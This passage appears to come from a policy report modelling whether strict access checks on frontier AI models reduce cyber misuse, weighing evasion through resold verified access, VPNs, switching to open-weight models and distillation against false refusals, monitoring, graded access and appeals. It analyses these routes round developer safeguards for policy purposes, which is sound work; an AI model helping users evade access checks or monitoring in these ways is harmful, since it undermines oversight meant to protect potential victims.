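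Some of the reviewed cases suggest how people might get round an identity check. After Rotterdam's port tightened security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, for instance by supplying access cards. Verified members of a cyber programme could sell their access in much the same way.

Online crime is a closer comparison than burglary for how often AI users would switch, because a burglar has to find another suitable house, while an AI user can download another model at home. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of 48 such services. Twenty-five came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent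 fewer visits than the old ones had.

Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, then recovered within about six weeks. That fall may overstate the seizures' effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Police seized 11 services in a second round in May 2023. All of them returned, and the number of attacks didn't clearly change.

These customers don't seem to have been sophisticated, since only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN. The recovery suggests that even unskilled people find a substitute within weeks if it is cheap and easy to use, so a study that ended after a month could badly overestimate how many had given up.

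People may also behave worse after moving. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit banned or restricted them. Both had fewer active users, newcomers and posts on the new sites, but members of one, a group of Donald Trump supporters, became more hostile. In the model's terms, *d* and hS both rose.

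The users who moved had already been more active than average on Reddit. If the same is true of AI misusers, the simple calculation is too favourable to the rule. Suppose the 20 percent who drop out would have done half the average harm. The others would then have done 1.125 times the average each, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1. If evaders go on doing that much harm, the rule increases total harm once switching makes people about 15 percent more harmful, compared with 33 percent in the simple calculation.

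### What makes a substitute more harmful

A misuser can do more harm with a substitute if nobody monitors its use or closes accounts, but less if the substitute is a weaker model. Suppose a misuser would do 2 units of harm with the original model if it were unmonitored, and the developer's monitoring prevents half of that, so h0 = 1. If the misuser switches to a model on their own computer, nobody intervenes, so hS is 2 times the substitute's usefulness relative to the original. The table uses the earlier shares of 20, 60 and 20 percent.

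| Usefulness of the substitute | hS | Harm under the rule, compared with 1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One half | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Two thirds | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Equal | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With these numbers, the rule increases harm once the substitute is more than two-thirds as useful for the crime as the original. This threshold depends heavily on how well the developer monitors its users. If monitoring prevented only a tenth of the harm, an equally good substitute would give an hS of about 1.11, and the rule would still reduce harm by about 13 percent. Turning misusers away therefore loses little protection when monitoring is poor, but a developer that monitors well may prevent more harm by keeping some of them as users.

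Nobody has published a good estimate of how much harm monitoring prevents. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a count of bans doesn't show how much damage those users had already done, or whether they carried on elsewhere.

### Why the benefit may not last

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in overall capability, as they do in cyber work. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government testers put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in May, and in July found another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

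Suppose a developer withholds a capability, and the best open-weight model is half as useful for that purpose at first but catches up after six months. With the numbers in the table, the rule reduces harm by 20 percent for the first six months and increases it by 40 percent for the next six, an average increase of 10 percent over the year. The developer would do better to relax the rule once the open model has caught up, although users who have already switched may not come back.

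A rule that always applies to the newest models can keep working for longer, because the capabilities it withholds keep advancing too. Its benefit then depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the newest models. If the lag were only a few weeks, the rule would achieve very little.

### Honest applicants refused by mistake

The inequality covers only misuse, but checks also refuse people who meant no harm. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are misusers. If a check refuses 90 percent of the misusers and 5 percent of everyone else, it refuses 90 misusers and 4,995 honest applicants. Fewer than 2 percent of the people it refuses are misusers, even though it judges about 95 percent of applicants correctly.

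The check doesn't prevent all the harm those 90 people would have done, because some evade it or switch. With the earlier shares and a substitute that leaves switchers as harmful as before (hS = 1), harm falls by only 18 units, the amount the 18 people who drop out would have done. If each unit costs victims $50,000, the check saves $900,000, or about $180 for each honest person refused. The check therefore costs more than it saves if a wrong refusal costs an honest applicant more than $180 on average.

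Many honest applicants would lose less than that, because they could use another service. But some find security holes for a living. If Lena has to turn down a client because she can't get access, a burglar may be the first to find the hole in that client's security. The calculation leaves out that harm, which could cost far more than $180.

### The case for strict rules

The best argument for strict rules is probably that they delay attackers. If refused attackers have to wait six months for an equivalent open-weight model, software companies can spend those months using the closed model to find and fix security holes in their products. An attack that depends on a patched hole will fail whichever model the attacker uses, so the benefit can last after open-weight models catch up. But the delay does little to protect software that nobody updates.

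Strict checks also help with prosecution, because they tie the developer's logs to a real name. This is a good reason to identify the people who get access but a weaker reason to refuse people, because a refused user who runs a model at home leaves the developer no logs.

The third argument is that strict rules deny help to the least skilled attackers. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* notes that open models speed up experts' work, but that attackers can't simply tell these models to run a fully automated campaign. A novice who needs the model to do everything would therefore lose much more from a refusal than an expert would.

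Keeping novices out may matter more than it used to. Anthropic found that, among the accounts it had banned, technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk users, but orchestration did, which presumably means how well users coordinated the AI's work. If a novice can now do serious damage with a good enough model, the people who drop out might otherwise have done serious harm.

Others think it is already too late to keep these abilities from attackers. A column in Lawfare argues that open-weight models have become extremely useful for offensive work, and cites an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cyber tasks. But structured tasks are easier than a whole campaign, so the evaluation doesn't show that a novice could carry out a campaign.

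### The case against strict rules

Strict rules can leave investigators with less evidence. In April 2018 the US authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for buying and selling commercial sex, and Congress made other sites liable for prostitution and trafficking that they facilitated. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* found that many operators moved their sites overseas, the market fragmented, and tips and evidence became harder to gather. GAO's findings don't show whether trafficking rose or fell, so they are better evidence that investigators lost information than that the seizure increased harm.

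AI developers could lose the ability to observe misusers in the same way. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes people with Chinese-language accounts who used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could learn of the plan because they had used its service, and it banned the accounts. If it had kept these people out from the start, it might never have known about the plan.

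The example also shows that misusers sometimes use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. Similarly, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) cites earlier research in which banned users became active on mainstream and fringe social media platforms at once. When Amazon stopped hosting the fringe platform Parler, Parler's users did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms. A misuser who already uses two AI models may lose little when one becomes unavailable.

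Strict rules may also weaken the country that makes them. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage American AI companies and the economies that rely on them, according to National Law Review. If customers move to Chinese AI systems, later American rules will reach fewer people, and American developers will have less say over the safeguards those customers encounter. The model leaves out this effect because it appears only in later years.

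The last objection is that strict rules exclude people for reasons that have little to do with misuse. A region ban in effect has a false-refusal rate of 100 percent for honest people in that region, compared with 5 percent in the earlier example.

### Graded access and narrower checks

Developers can give people different levels of access instead of accepting or refusing them outright. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes to keep the most capable systems off the open market and grant access according to need, the organisation's responsibility, its safeguards and the consequences of misuse. The provider would verify identity, keep logs and be able to revoke access. The proposal also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, even for trusted users.

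Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, need a different kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this access by how much of the model evaluators can use, what information they get about it and how long they have. The paper proposes access levels that match the requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The levels are based on public information, so they may differ from what companies provide.

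RUSI would borrow principles from information security, such as giving people only the access their task needs and ending it when the task is over. Under such a scheme, Lena might get stronger tools for two weeks to test one client's website. A stolen account would be less useful to a thief, but Lena would have to apply again for every job.

MAIAM grades whole systems, but it is often better to restrict only a system's dangerous capabilities. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants want the restricted cyber functions, and all 100 misusers are among them. Checking only those 5,000, with the same error rates, still stops 90 misusers but wrongly refuses only 245 people. The break-even cost of a wrong refusal rises from $180 to about $3,700. This estimate is optimistic because some misusers will find ordinary functions good enough, but the gain is large enough that the narrower check could miss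 quite a few of them and still be the better choice.

### Conduct instead of nationality

The US government partly dropped its nationality test within two weeks. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and its trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Their access then depended on whether the government trusted their employer.

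Vetting individual foreigners makes more sense for an AI company's employees than for its customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues for a published, risk-based framework for vetting employees who handle unreleased models, weights or sensitive evaluations. There are few such employees and a theft could do enormous damage, which justifies the expense of a careful review. Reviewing every chatbot user the same way would be far too expensive.

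For ordinary users, conduct is a better test than nationality or stated purpose. It bears directly on misuse and is hard to fake for long, because a misuser eventually has to ask for what they want. But the developer learns about the misuse only after it has begun, so watching conduct works better for crimes that take many requests, such as ransomware, than for cases in which a single answer could be disastrous.

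Developers could also warn people before banning them. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling people that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. A warning like that would probably deter curious teenagers more than professional criminals.

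### Common standards

If every AI provider applied the same check, a refused user would have fewer places to go. The best evidence for this comes from online piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied court-ordered blocks in the United Kingdom. When internet providers blocked one dominant site in 2012, its users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs. When internet providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell and use of legal subscription services rose by 7 to 12 percent. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar results.

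Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the time and effort of finding another site. In the model, common standards would turn some switchers into drop-outs. If half the switchers gave up, the shares would become 20 percent evading, 30 percent switching and 50 percent dropping out, and the limit on hS would rise from 1.33 to 2.67.

Internet providers can't block a model that is already on somebody's computer. The Atlantic Council wants the United States to bring in allies, which would help with hosted services in Europe or Singapore but would not bind Chinese developers. The November chip rule relies more on the threat of penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat gives Malaysia a reason to cooperate but has little effect on files that anyone can copy.

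Common standards could also make mistakes worse. If all the large developers shared a list of banned users, somebody wrongly on it would have no accountable provider left, like a Somali money-transfer firm that every bank has turned down. Shared, published standards could also have an advantage, according to RUSI, because a developer could point to them when a government pressed it for special terms. Developers could get that benefit by agreeing on criteria and procedures without sharing names.

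### Safe harbours and appeals

Some banks wanted a safe harbour, which would protect them if they carried out set checks. This protection is most useful where the law makes providers afraid of their customers. The November chip rule comes close to doing that, because it puts duties on both chip suppliers and data centres. A published list of sufficient checks could persuade a nervous data centre to keep small Chinese-owned renters instead of refusing them all.

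Most AI developers have no such liability, so a safe harbour would change little for them now. If legislators introduce liability, they should make the safe harbour depend on continued monitoring as well as initial checks. Otherwise a developer could collect a passport scan, ignore what the customer does and still be protected.

Appeals reduce the harm to honest people, but they lower total harm only if they don't let too many misusers back in. In the example with 4,995 wrong refusals, suppose appeals restore access to 80 percent of those people and to 10 percent of the misusers who were stopped. That leaves 999 honest people and 81 misusers refused. The saving falls from $900,000 to $810,000, but the break-even cost of a wrong refusal rises from $180 to about $810.

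At $300 per manual review, hearing appeals from all 4,995 honest applicants would cost about $1.5 million, more than the whole check saves. Hearing appeals from the 245 people refused under the narrower check would cost $73,500, so developers should narrow the check first. Appeals also work much better if people learn why they were refused, which is easier to explain for an illegible identity card than for a match in a secret database.

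### A lawful route for low-risk users

Where the law allows it, a developer could offer people in a restricted country a service with tight usage limits and no advanced cyber or biological capabilities. A student in Minsk who wants help with an essay would then not need a VPN, and the developer would keep logs of the student's use. An American export rule could permit this through a general licence, as the Treasury does for humanitarian aid.

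This could also make the remaining evaders easier to find. Suppose 1,000 people in the country evade the ban and 10 of them are misusers. If 800 of the honest ones move to the lawful service, misusers make up 5 percent of the remaining 200, up from 1 percent, so each suspicious account is more worth investigating. Resellers would also lose many of their customers.

The main risk is distillation. A laboratory could open thousands of accounts on the limited service and collect its answers, as Anthropic alleges Alibaba's operators did on the full service. A weaker model would be less worth copying, so a developer might offer one no better than the open-weight models people there can already download. Students might still prefer it if it worked well in their language, but those who wanted the best model would have as much reason as before to buy a VPN.
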